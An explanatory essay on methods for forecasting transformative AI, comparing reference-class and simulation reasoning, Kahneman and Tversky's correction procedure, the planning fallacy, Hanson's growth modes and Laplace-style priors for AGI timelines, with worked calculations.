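# Probability distributions and simulations in forecasting transformative technology

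## What distributional and simulation reasoning are

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a technology will arrive and how it will affect the world. Forecasters use two broad kinds of reasoning. In distributional reasoning, they assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, usually by looking at how similar cases turned out. In simulation reasoning, they work through how events would unfold, whether in their heads, on paper using the laws of physics, or on a computer. Both can produce a chart of probability against years, and readers can't tell from the chart alone what evidence it is based on.

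One example is the question of when AI will be able to do all the work of AI researchers. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, defines that work broadly as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems."

A distributional answer starts from how long machines took to master other skills. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level in 1957 to a rating above the best human's in 2006. Grace (2020) estimated about 38 years for the same progress in English draughts. AI Impacts' companion pages list more than 30 years for Go, about 21 for StarCraft (to high professional level only), about ten for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy from eye images (starting just below expert level) and three for ImageNet image classification. The median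 of these six durations is around 26 years. A forecaster who thinks AI systems became beginner-level researchers in, say, 2024 would then put the middle of the range at 2050, the fast end at 2027 and the slow end at 2073. Apart from the choice of 2024, this calculation uses no information about how AI research works.

A simulation forecast starts from how AI research works. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their computer model simulates AI progress over time, including how automation changes the pace of further progress. In November 2026 they kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a figure they derived from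 an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. The median date among those futures was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the whole team settled on 2027 as likely, barring a deliberate slowdown.

The two middle dates, 2050 and February 2027, are 23 years apart, but it would be premature to dismiss either. The first rests on six cases that range from three years to 49, so a different choice of cases would change it a lot. Less than three months before producing the second, the same group gave a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%, even in the most aggressive version of its forecast.

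### What counts as transformative

A transformative technology is one whose effects would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) set this threshold for AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Because the threshold leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more concrete version, which AI could meet in any of three ways without being able to do everything a person can. AI systems could become able to perform every function of human scientists in developing another technology that drives such a transition. They could become able to do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016. Or an AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver of the transition.

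"Transformative" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary usage. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that people also apply the word to AI's effects on business organizations and to surveillance that might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments. They judge these effects far smaller than those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. One recent set of forecasts does distinguish between sizes of impact. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Experts on average gave a 35% probability to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture,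 and 11% to the next level up, that of the rise of humans.

Karnofsky counts two such transitions in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. That shows they can happen, but two cases are almost no help in predicting when the next one will come.

### Singular and distributional data

Most of this subject rests on a distinction that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) between two types of information a forecaster may have. Singular data are evidence about the particular case, while distributional data show how outcomes were spread across similar cases. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular data, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional data.

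Kahneman and Tversky argued that people lean on singular data even when these are scanty and unreliable, and that neglect of the other kind is perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. Their example is a building schedule. The planner thinks about this building and sees no particular reason for a late delivery, a strike or a spell of bad weather. But suppose there are ten such possible disturbances, independent of one another, each with a 5% chance. The chance that none of them occurs is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, about 60%, so the schedule fails four times in ten although every single cause of failure was unlikely. Someone who asks instead how long such projects usually take does not have to list the disturbances, because past completion times already include them. (The same paper sets out a five-step procedure for combining the two kinds of data.)

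That remedy needs past cases. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that many prediction problems are "essentially unique," in the sense that little or no relevant distributional information exists, so the expert has only singular data to go on. Their two examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia. Both concern the future of a technology, which is unsurprising because new technologies attract forecasters by differing from what came before, and the more a technology differs, the fewer past cases resemble it.

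### Two meanings of "distribution"

The word "distribution" can mean two things that look identical on paper. A frequency distribution shows how often each outcome was observed, such as the share of published novels of a given type that sold more than 15,000 copies. A credence distribution shows how likely someone thinks each outcome is, whatever that belief is based on.

Kahneman and Tversky took care to say that distributional data are not the same as a Bayesian prior. A prior is a person's credence in a hypothesis H before some piece of evidence E arrives. Bayes' theorem then gives the revised credence:

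$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

P(H) is a prior only because it comes before the new evidence, whereas data are distributional because of their content. If a publisher reads a manuscript and then looks up the sales of similar books, the prior is based on singular data and the sales figures are the new evidence. Looking up the sales first would reverse these roles without changing the information.

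A technology with no past cases has no distributional data, but the rules of probability still allow anyone to write down a prior for it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. For questions about dates, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Nobody has observed such an event, so the curve summarizes opinion and contains no observed frequencies. The opinion may be well informed, but a larger sample only makes the estimate of the average opinion more precise. Grace and colleagues make this point about their chart, where the uncertainty band around the average narrowed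 between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, not because the answers converged.

### Three meanings of "simulation"

Imagining is the oldest kind of simulation. In *The simulation heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) proposed that people answer many questions about events by mentally doing something like running a model. A person can keep the starting conditions or change one, and can let the story run freely or fix an ending and look for a path to it. Kahneman and Tversky argued that this gives people a sense of how easily different outcomes could come about, not necessarily a single story, and that people use this sense of ease to judge likelihood.

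Forecasters also simulate possible futures in writing. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, one period at a time. They began with the period up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. The result is one path among many. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

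The second meaning of simulation is calculation from physical law. Physicists worked out whether an atomic bomb was possible before anyone had built one, and an engineer can do the same for any device whose parts obey well-tested equations. Such a calculation can show that a device would work, but not when it will be built, because that depends on money, effort and luck, which the equations leave out. AI forecasting has a similar approach. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) contrasts extrapolation from past AI capabilities with first-principles reasoning from facts such as the resource use of the human brain and the supply of training data for each kind of task. Those facts constrain a forecast, though far less tightly than the laws of physics constrain a machine.

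The third meaning is the simulation model, a set of equations or rules that a computer steps forward in time. Modelers commonly run such a model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs (Monte Carlo simulation) and plot the results. The plot shows how often each result occurred across runs of the program, not how often it occurs in the world. If the rules are wrong, running the program more times will not correct the results. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out in 1977 that intuition also enters a simulation through the choice of variables, their weights and the starting values.

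The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* and the November forecast, originally used METR's time horizon to estimate when coding would be fully automated. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. Changes to a model's rules can move a forecast as much as news can. When the group rebuilt its model in late 2025, the expected date of full coding automation moved three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the shift to more modest assumptions about how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

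Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation is unrelated to the use of simulations in forecasting.

### How to read the numbers

A few statistical terms recur in nearly every forecast, and one example from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel illustrates them. The panel forecast whether most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercial system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it does happen, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

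A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the probability lies, so 2039 is the 25th percentile here and 2065 the 75th. The 50th percentile, 2050, is the median. Forecasters tend to quote the median because a few extreme answers can shift the mean a lot. In an earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2014) let respondents pick any year up to 5000. The median year for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because answers could fall in the very distant future but not in the past.

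The panel's probabilities for each date are also conditional on the event happening before 2100. Multiplying them by 0.8, the probability that it does, gives the unconditional probabilities.

| Year | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore passes 50% around 2057, if probability builds up evenly between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate because the panel's figures are medians of individual answers. A headline that gives 2050 as the median without the condition puts the date about seven years too early.

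Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If the experts are well calibrated, about four in five of the events they give an 80% chance will happen. A single forecast cannot show this, since either outcome is consistent with an 80% chance. The test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, and people generally do badly on it. Kahneman and Tversky describe studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value should have fallen outside these ranges about 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. Nobody can yet run the test properly for AGI forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

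### Why both methods are heuristics

A heuristic is a rule that gives a usable answer without a full analysis, provided that certain conditions hold. Kahneman and Tversky used the word for mental habits, but it also suits the more formal methods. They found that the conditions do hold for weather forecasters. When forecasters gave ranges for the next day's temperature, the true value fell outside about as often as the stated probabilities implied. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and feedback, because the same patterns of indicators recur and the forecaster soon learns what followed.

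Counting past cases works when there are many of them and the process that produced them has not changed. For a simulation to work, its rules must include every step that matters and remain true in the conditions the forecast covers.

Both kinds of reasoning have trouble with the opening question. Each of the six skills had a clear measure of success, such as a rating or a score against expert answers, but AI research has no comparably clear measure. Unlike chess programs, which did not write their successors, AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, so the old durations may come from a slower process. The AI Futures model includes that feedback, but its developers had to guess how strong it is. In November 2026, the estimate derived from METR's report was well above nearly everything they had simulated. Lifland and colleagues considered explanations ranging from wrong parameter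 values to missing structure, but could not firmly conclude which was responsible.

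## Forecasting from similar past cases

The calculation from chess, Go and the other four skills treated AI research as a typical member of its class and used nothing else about it. Forecasters usually do know something about the case in front of them, and the difficulty is how much weight to give that knowledge. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step answer in 1977. Later researchers developed the idea under the name reference class forecasting, also known as taking the "outside view." (The "inside view" is a forecast from the details of the case itself.)

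### The five-step correction

Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the procedure with an expert who has to predict the sales of a new book.

1. Choose a reference class, such as books by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. A broad class has plenty of data but may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison. A narrow one may be so small that the new book falls outside its range.
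2. Estimate how outcomes vary within the class. Here the average book sells 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the singular data. The expert likes the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
4. Estimate predictability, meaning the correlation ρ between the expert's predictions and the actual results. It is 0 if the predictions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. An expert without records can ask how often they would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If the answer is a proportion p, then 2p − 1 is a rough substitute for ρ, so 80% gives 0.6.
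5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average, keeping only the fraction ρ of the distance between them.

$$4{,}000 + 0.6 \times (12{,}000 - 4{,}000) = 8{,}800$$

An expert whose impressions had nothing to do with sales should predict 4,000 for every book, and one who was never wrong should stay at 12,000. Most people skip the correction and match the prediction to their impression, so they predict that a manuscript they judge better than 95% of the others will be in the top 5% of sales.

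The method's weak point is estimating ρ. Kahneman and Tversky call the pair-counting shortcut crude, and its error can be large. If predictions and sales both followed bell curves, getting 80% of pairs right would mean a correlation of about 0.81, and the corrected estimate would be nearly 10,500. Kahneman and Tversky also warn that people overestimate ρ for their own predictions, because outcomes look predictable in hindsight and successful hunches are easy to remember.

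A similar rule gives the range around the estimate. If an interval of width c covers 90% of the class, the 90% interval for the particular book has the width

$$c\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

This assumes bell curves and a straight-line relation between predictions and outcomes. With ρ = 0.4, the interval is still 92% as wide as the one for the class, which many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found hard to believe. With ρ = 0.6 it is 80% as wide, and ρ must reach 0.87 to halve the width. So unless forecasters can predict individual cases very well, nearly all the uncertainty in the class remains, and choosing the right class matters more than studying the case.

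### Evidence from repeated tasks

In 1977 nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure, as its inventors acknowledged. Much of the later evidence concerns the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own projects to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis when they would submit it. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they had given for the worst case. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not finished when record-keeping stopped two semesters later.

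The predictions did contain information, since their correlation with the actual times was 0.77. But the five-step formula shrinks exaggerated differences between cases and leaves most of the optimism that everyone shares. If a student predicts 33.9 days, the class average is 55.5 and ρ is 0.77, the corrected estimate is 38.9 days, which removes less than a quarter of the error. The correlation measures whether the students who expected to take longer did take longer, and it would be just as high if every student were three weeks too optimistic.

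When projects are too different to compare by cost, Kahneman and Tversky advised predicting the percentage by which each will exceed its budget, because plans are unrealistic for much the same reasons everywhere. This method also deals with shared optimism. The theses took about 1.6 times as long as predicted, so a student who expects to need 34 days should allow about 55.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, did this for transport in a 2002 study with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl. They compared the final costs of 258 projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. On average, rail projects cost about 45% more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. A planner with a $1 billion estimate for a railway would therefore start from $1.45 billion. Some estimates may be deliberately low because promoters want approval, but past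 overruns include that effect too. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, describes a dataset of 4,000 American and British projects intended to supply distributions of this kind.

In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues told participants to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions, and the optimistic bias disappeared. Without such instructions, people tended to blame earlier delays on outside and temporary causes, which gave them no reason to expect a delay this time. Observers who predicted when someone else would finish made more use of past experience, but the dates they predicted were too late.

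*Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020) reports more mixed results. In two studies with 322 participants, people who knew that they tended to finish late were no less optimistic about their current project. In four further studies with 1,425 participants in all, Friesdorf had people recall how long relevant past projects had taken and use those times as a reference class. Their predictions became less biased in three of the four studies.

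All these tasks closely resemble the past cases used to forecast them. In an especially clear example from *Inside/Outside View*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, just as they remembered doing with similar work. Technologies that would remake the economy have no past cases that resemble them so closely.

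### Outcomes beyond the record

An expert told to cut a forecast from 12,000 to 8,800 could object that the procedure pulls every forecast toward the average, so it will almost never predict an outcome beyond all previous ones. Kahneman and Tversky agree, but they reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly calling many ordinary cases exceptional, and that in most situations this does more harm than good.

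Whether it does depends on the stakes. Suppose that sales follow a bell curve and that 12,000 copies is two standard deviations above the average, so about 2% of books sell that many. (Real sales have a longer tail, but a bell curve simplifies the arithmetic.) If the correlation ρ between guesses and sales is 0.6, about 16% of the manuscripts guessed to sell 12,000 copies will sell at least that many. A publisher who treats them all as best-sellers will be wrong about five times for every success.

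Say a false alarm costs $10,000 in unsold copies and a missed best-seller costs $20,000 in lost sales. Over 100 such manuscripts, treating them all as best-sellers wastes $840,000, while treating none of them that way loses $320,000, and Kahneman and Tversky are right. If a missed best-seller costs $200,000, the loss from caution rises to $3.2 million and they are wrong. In general, with p as the chance of the exceptional outcome, it pays to prepare for it when

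$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The best estimate of sales is still 8,800, but the publisher should prepare for a large reprint because of the 16%. Kahneman and Tversky make a similar point elsewhere in the same paper, saying that the 98% interval may matter more than the best estimate when a decision depends on extreme outcomes. Their reply holds for a single-number prediction, but decisions with lopsided stakes need the whole distribution.

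A distribution is least reliable at its extremes, especially when there are few past cases. If a new case is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with n past cases, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding them all and the same chance of falling below them all. For the six skills, this gives a one in seven chance that AI research takes machines longer than chess did (49 years), and a one in seven chance that it takes less time than image classification did (three years). A range of three to 49 years therefore leaves out 29% of the probability. This calculation doesn't show how far outside that range an outcome might fall, and the harm from failing to anticipate it may depend mostly on that distance.

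Appeals to high stakes can also be abused. If people can claim any loss they like, the inequality justifies preparing for every prophecy, however unlikely, and false alarms multiply again. The economist Robin Hanson offered a possible example of a false alarm in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small group of self-improving AIs to take over the world if Engelbart's team came nowhere near doing so. Yudkowsky thought human brains were the better precedent, because they did take over.

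### Which class fits advanced AI

Hanson's own reference class is much larger in scale. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, many derived from population figures. The preferred fit has three periods, or modes, of steady exponential growth. Hanson placed the growth of animal brains before them as a possible earlier mode.

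| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The industrial figures look odd because this model treats industrialization as a slow transition that was still under way in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years. Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble one of the last three. Dividing the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of those speed-ups gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

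That is far more precise than the evidence allows. Hanson's other model, a simple sum of four exponential curves, fits nearly as well (an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%), but it gives next doubling times from under three weeks to four years and transition dates from 1963 to 2162. Hanson also tested both models on data up to 1900 and concluded that their timing was less reliable than their growth rates. By my arithmetic, the preferred model implies world growth of about 5.5% a year by 2020, but actual growth was between 3% and 4% in the 2010s and was not accelerating.

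A pseudonymous LessWrong writer, taw, used a different class of past cases and reached the opposite conclusion. Taw grouped belief in a "singularity," here meaning a sudden transformation by AI that improves itself, with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. According to taw, those beliefs have a success rate of 0%.

The two classes count different things. Hanson counted changes that happened, whether or not anyone predicted them, and taw counted predictions. A long list of failed prophecies is a good reason to give little weight to the mere fact that someone is prophesying. It can't show that new worlds never arrive, because farming and industry each brought one. (Nor does a record of no successes make the chance zero, as Laplace's rule for such cases implies.)

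Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and showed how easy it is to play by adding a third class. This class contains the origin of life and the appearance of human design alongside evolution, and it suggests that people who expect things to continue roughly as before end up looking absurdly cautious. Whatever happens with AI, someone will be able to say afterward that it obviously resembled their class and not the others. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

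Yudkowsky accepted the method for ordinary projects, and *Planning Fallacy* (Yudkowsky 2007) recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about this one. The disagreement is about how similar the cases have to be, and it goes back at least to an email exchange in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky argued that the method needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, meaning separate draws from the same process, and that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to give an outside view of when it would come.

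Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't need such a strong condition, and proposed a class made up of past predictions of events that the predictor said were unlike anything before. Forecasters could find out how often those events happened and how long they took, then use regression to adjust for other features of the predictions. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had invented this class after the question had been raised and with a fair idea of what it would show. No existing source listed its members, so whoever compiled the list would tend to remember the successes or the failures, depending on the answer they wanted.

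I think Hanson is right that near-identical cases are too much to ask. Kahneman and Tversky were willing to forecast England's share of the world market for a new kind of urban transport from its shares in other advanced technologies, which are far from identical. The drawback of a mixed class is a wide distribution. Yudkowsky's point about the order of events is harder to answer. Forecasters can reduce the problem by fixing the class and its membership rule before they look up any outcomes. This keeps them from choosing cases to get a particular result, but the class may still be irrelevant to the forecast.

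Yudkowsky later gave a more usable test of relevance than the one from 2005. The new case should differ from the past cases no more than they differ from one another, and similar forces should be at work in all of them. Students' essays easily meet both conditions. The growth modes might meet the first, if only because brains, hunting, farming and industry are so unlike each other, but it's hard to name a force that all four share. In the comments, Hanson denied trying to end the discussion with a single extrapolation and described inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. On his account, abstractions should be judged by how well people have tested them, so "self-improving" needs a track record as much as "growth mode" does.

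### One question, two answers

If AI systems can do most mental work as well as people can and companies use them widely, how fast will the world economy grow?

One reasonable class is the major technologies of recent decades. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson (2008) noted that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003 and that no particular technology left much of a mark on it, despite enormous technical change. If AI is like those technologies, output will keep doubling about every 15 years. Another reasonable class is the innovations that changed the growth rate itself. Farming sped growth up about 250 times and industry about 60 times, by the article's figures, and dividing 15 years by those factors gives a doubling time of three weeks or three months. (Hanson gives a week to a month, which fits the 6.3-year doubling time of the earlier model better.)

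The historical record doesn't settle which reference class to use. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says it is unclear whether to focus on the very long trend of accelerating growth or the recent trend of stagnant growth.

Hanson chose his reference class with an argument about mechanism. Farming, mining, transport and construction are each a small part of a rich economy, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them would add little to overall growth. But wages make up about two-thirds of income, so a machine that can replace workers would affect almost the whole economy at once. This argument is good, but it relies on the inside view. Anyone who accepts it has used singular data about AI to pick the class, so the forecast depends on that reasoning at least as much as on the history of farming.

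A forecaster who can't choose between two reference classes might put 90% on ordinary technologies and 10% on a class in which the economy doubles every three months. Over one year, the economy would grow by 4.7% in the first case and become 16 times as large in the second. The median forecast is 4.7% growth and the average is about 150%, which matches neither case. It is better to report the two outcomes separately, each with its probability.

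### What "outside view" has come to mean

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the phrase had come to cover too many methods to be useful. Besides reference classes, Kokotajlo had heard people apply it to extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on Kokotajlo's lists of both outside views and inside views. Kokotajlo's impression was that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

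Kokotajlo's complaint is mainly that people take evidence for reference classes, such as the experiments on the planning fallacy, as support for other methods also called "outside view". One of his examples is suspecting a bias and shifting an estimate by whatever amount feels right. There is some evidence that this works badly. When Buehler and colleagues asked the thesis students to assume that everything would go wrong, their predictions became less optimistic on average but no more accurate, missing by 23.2 days compared with 22.6 for their best guesses. Kokotajlo recommended replacing both "outside view" and "inside view" with the name of the actual method, but wanted people to keep using reference classes and most of the other methods.

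Two later reviews of Kokotajlo's post defend the term "outside view." One reviewer finds the distinction between inside and outside views extremely helpful in practice and argues that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a term, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy." On this view, asking what someone means would be enough, and the slogan "taboo the outside view" has made some conversations worse. Kokotajlo called this milder advice sensible but stood by the original because people disagree widely about what the phrase means and what authority it carries.

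The other reviewer agrees that calling Hanson's growth modes an "outside view" overstated the strength of the argument. The reviewer still uses "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that either is better. That seems a reasonable compromise for conversation, but Kokotajlo's rule is safer for a published forecast, because readers who know the reference class and the number of cases in it can judge how much to trust the forecast.

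## Priors for events that have never happened

Forecasters often estimate an event's probability from how often it has happened before, but this doesn't work for an event that has never happened. Researchers have tried to build artificial general intelligence since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and they have not succeeded in any year so far. The observed success rate is zero, but that can't be the right probability, because every invention had a success rate of zero until it first worked. Forecasters can use several rules to get a probability above zero from such a record, and the rules differ mostly in what they assume before the first attempt.

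### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest rule comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats history as a series of trials with the same unknown chance p of success, and it starts with every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. A run of n failures has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so each failure shifts weight toward low values of p. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of p under the new weights:

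$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the rule without calculus. Someone rolls a ball across a table and marks where it stops, then rolls more balls and counts any that stop to the left of the mark as successes. If n balls have all stopped to the right, the next ball has n + 2 possible places in the left-to-right order of the balls, and it is equally likely to take any of them. Only one of those places is to the left of the mark, so the probability that the next ball is a success is 1/(n + 2).

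Multiplying the chances of failure over the next m trials gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one success is m/(n + m + 1). With 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

Laplace's rule requires well-defined trials and a constant chance of success, p, which is doubtful for research. Its assumption that all values of p are equally likely is a worse problem, because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. With one trial per year, this implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year of the Dartmouth workshop and a 91% chance within ten years. The blog post *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* also notes that the assumption makes a p between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed.

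The answer can also depend on how one divides time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. A seismologist who counts the decade as one trial gets a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet. A colleague who counts it as ten yearly trials gets 52%. The results differ because, before seeing any data, the first seismologist gave a quiet decade a 50% chance and the second gave it 9%.

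Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to cut time into ever smaller pieces. After T years without a success, the chance of none in the next t years then approaches

$$\frac{1}{1+t/T}$$

For AI this again gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. The choice of units no longer matters, but Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule still works badly when there was good reason to expect a long wait.

### Semi-informative priors

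A forecaster in 1956 did have such a reason, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, therefore replaced the coin toss with a first-trial probability f that the forecaster chooses. The work, published by Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. In the version Davidson uses most, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

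$$\frac{1}{1/f+n}$$

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

$$\frac{m}{1/f+n+m-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case f = 1/2. With f = 1/300, the chance for 2021–2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%. The formula reproduces Davidson's published results for other values too.

| First-trial probability | Median wait, as expected in 1956 | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|
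| 1/2 | 1 year | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.5% |

The 64 failures do surprisingly little here. With f = 1/300 they lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, and without them the 16-year figure would have been 5.1%. A forecaster who expected a wait of centuries learns little from a wait of decades. (A further setting, the number of "virtual successes," controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 reduces the 4.2% to 3.6%.)

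The forecast depends almost entirely on f, which Davidson estimates from reference classes, so the forecaster must again choose a class. One class is 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, in a median time of 75 years. Because that list leaves out failures, Davidson's conservative estimate from it is a 25% chance of success in a century, or f = 1/300. The optimistic estimate is 1/50. Davidson also derives estimates of about 1/170 from notable mathematical conjectures and less than 1/130 from the rarity of transformative technologies. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and favors a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

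The starting date matters less than one might expect. Starting in 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the probability from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.2% if every year counts equally, but only to 3.1% if each year is weighted by its technological progress.

A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" and called the whole approach useless. The first part is fair, but f doesn't have to describe a real event. It can summarize how long the forecaster expected the work to take, which is how Davidson chooses it. The formula also has a related flaw, since it makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI, when the field had barely begun. Davidson checked how much this matters with models in which AGI requires several independent achievements.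 With the same chance of success in the first century, the 4.2% rose to 5.4% for two achievements and 6.9% for a hundred.

### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort in a growing field. Davidson's second version counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. It keeps the yearly answer for a field that grows by 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research. Counts of papers suggest that AI research grew by about 11% a year, so each year held about 2.5 ordinary years' worth of trials. The 64 failed years become about 160 and the next 16 become about 40:

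$$\frac{40}{300+160+40-1} \approx 8\%$$

Faster growth increases the number of past failures as well as the number of future trials. At any constant growth rate, the probability stays below 20%, because the past contains four times as many trials as the next 16 years. Only acceleration or a later starting date can raise it above that.

The use of computation was accelerating, and Davidson's third version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. One of its estimates treats a doubling of research effort as equivalent to five doublings of computation, which makes a tenfold increase in computation equivalent to about 11 ordinary years. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper by 2036 and the largest training run costs $100 billion, computation would grow by a factor of about two million, equivalent to 69 ordinary years, and the chance of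 AGI would be 13%. If spending reached only $100 million, the chance would be 7%. Other ways of setting f for computation, based on estimates of how much computation the brain and evolution used, gave higher figures and raised Davidson's central estimate to 15%.

| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
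| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

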